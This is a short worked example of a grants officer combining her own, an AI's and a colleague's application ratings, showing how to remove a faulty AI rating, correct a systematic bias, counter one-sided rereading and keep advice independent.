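Suppose a grants officer rates applications from 0 to 100 with help from an AI and a colleague. All three have been about equally accurate in the past, and their errors seem unrelated, so she gives their ratings equal weight. She keeps a record for each application.

| What she records | Her own rating | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the application before seeing any advice | 58 | 58 |
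| Sees the AI's rating of 74 | 58 | 66 |
| Rereads the application and finds a good training plan she had missed (+4) | 62 | 68 |
| Gets a rating of 66 from a colleague who has seen neither rating | 62 | 67 |
| Learns that the AI was rating applications only by their length, and removes its 74 | 62 | 64 |
| Looks for weaknesses she had missed, and finds that the budget omits travel (−3) | 59 | 62.5 |

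She doesn't give the AI her first rating, in case it adjusts its own to match. When she learns about the fault, she can remove the 74 exactly and keep her colleague's rating and the points for the training plan.

The plan needs more thought because she found it only after the AI's high rating led her to reread the application. She keeps the four points because the plan is a real strength, regardless of what prompted her to look. But the rating had encouraged her to look only for strengths, so she searches just as carefully for weaknesses and finds that the travel costs are missing.

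If the AI had instead assessed the applications properly but added ten points to every long one, its rating would still be useful. She would change the 74 to 64 and average all three ratings, which gives 63.

Her colleague's rating counts in full only because he gave it independently. If he had seen the AI's 74 first, it might have influenced his 66, and removing the AI's rating from her record would not have removed that influence. She would have had to ask whether he wrote down a rating before he saw the AI's and, if so, use that one.
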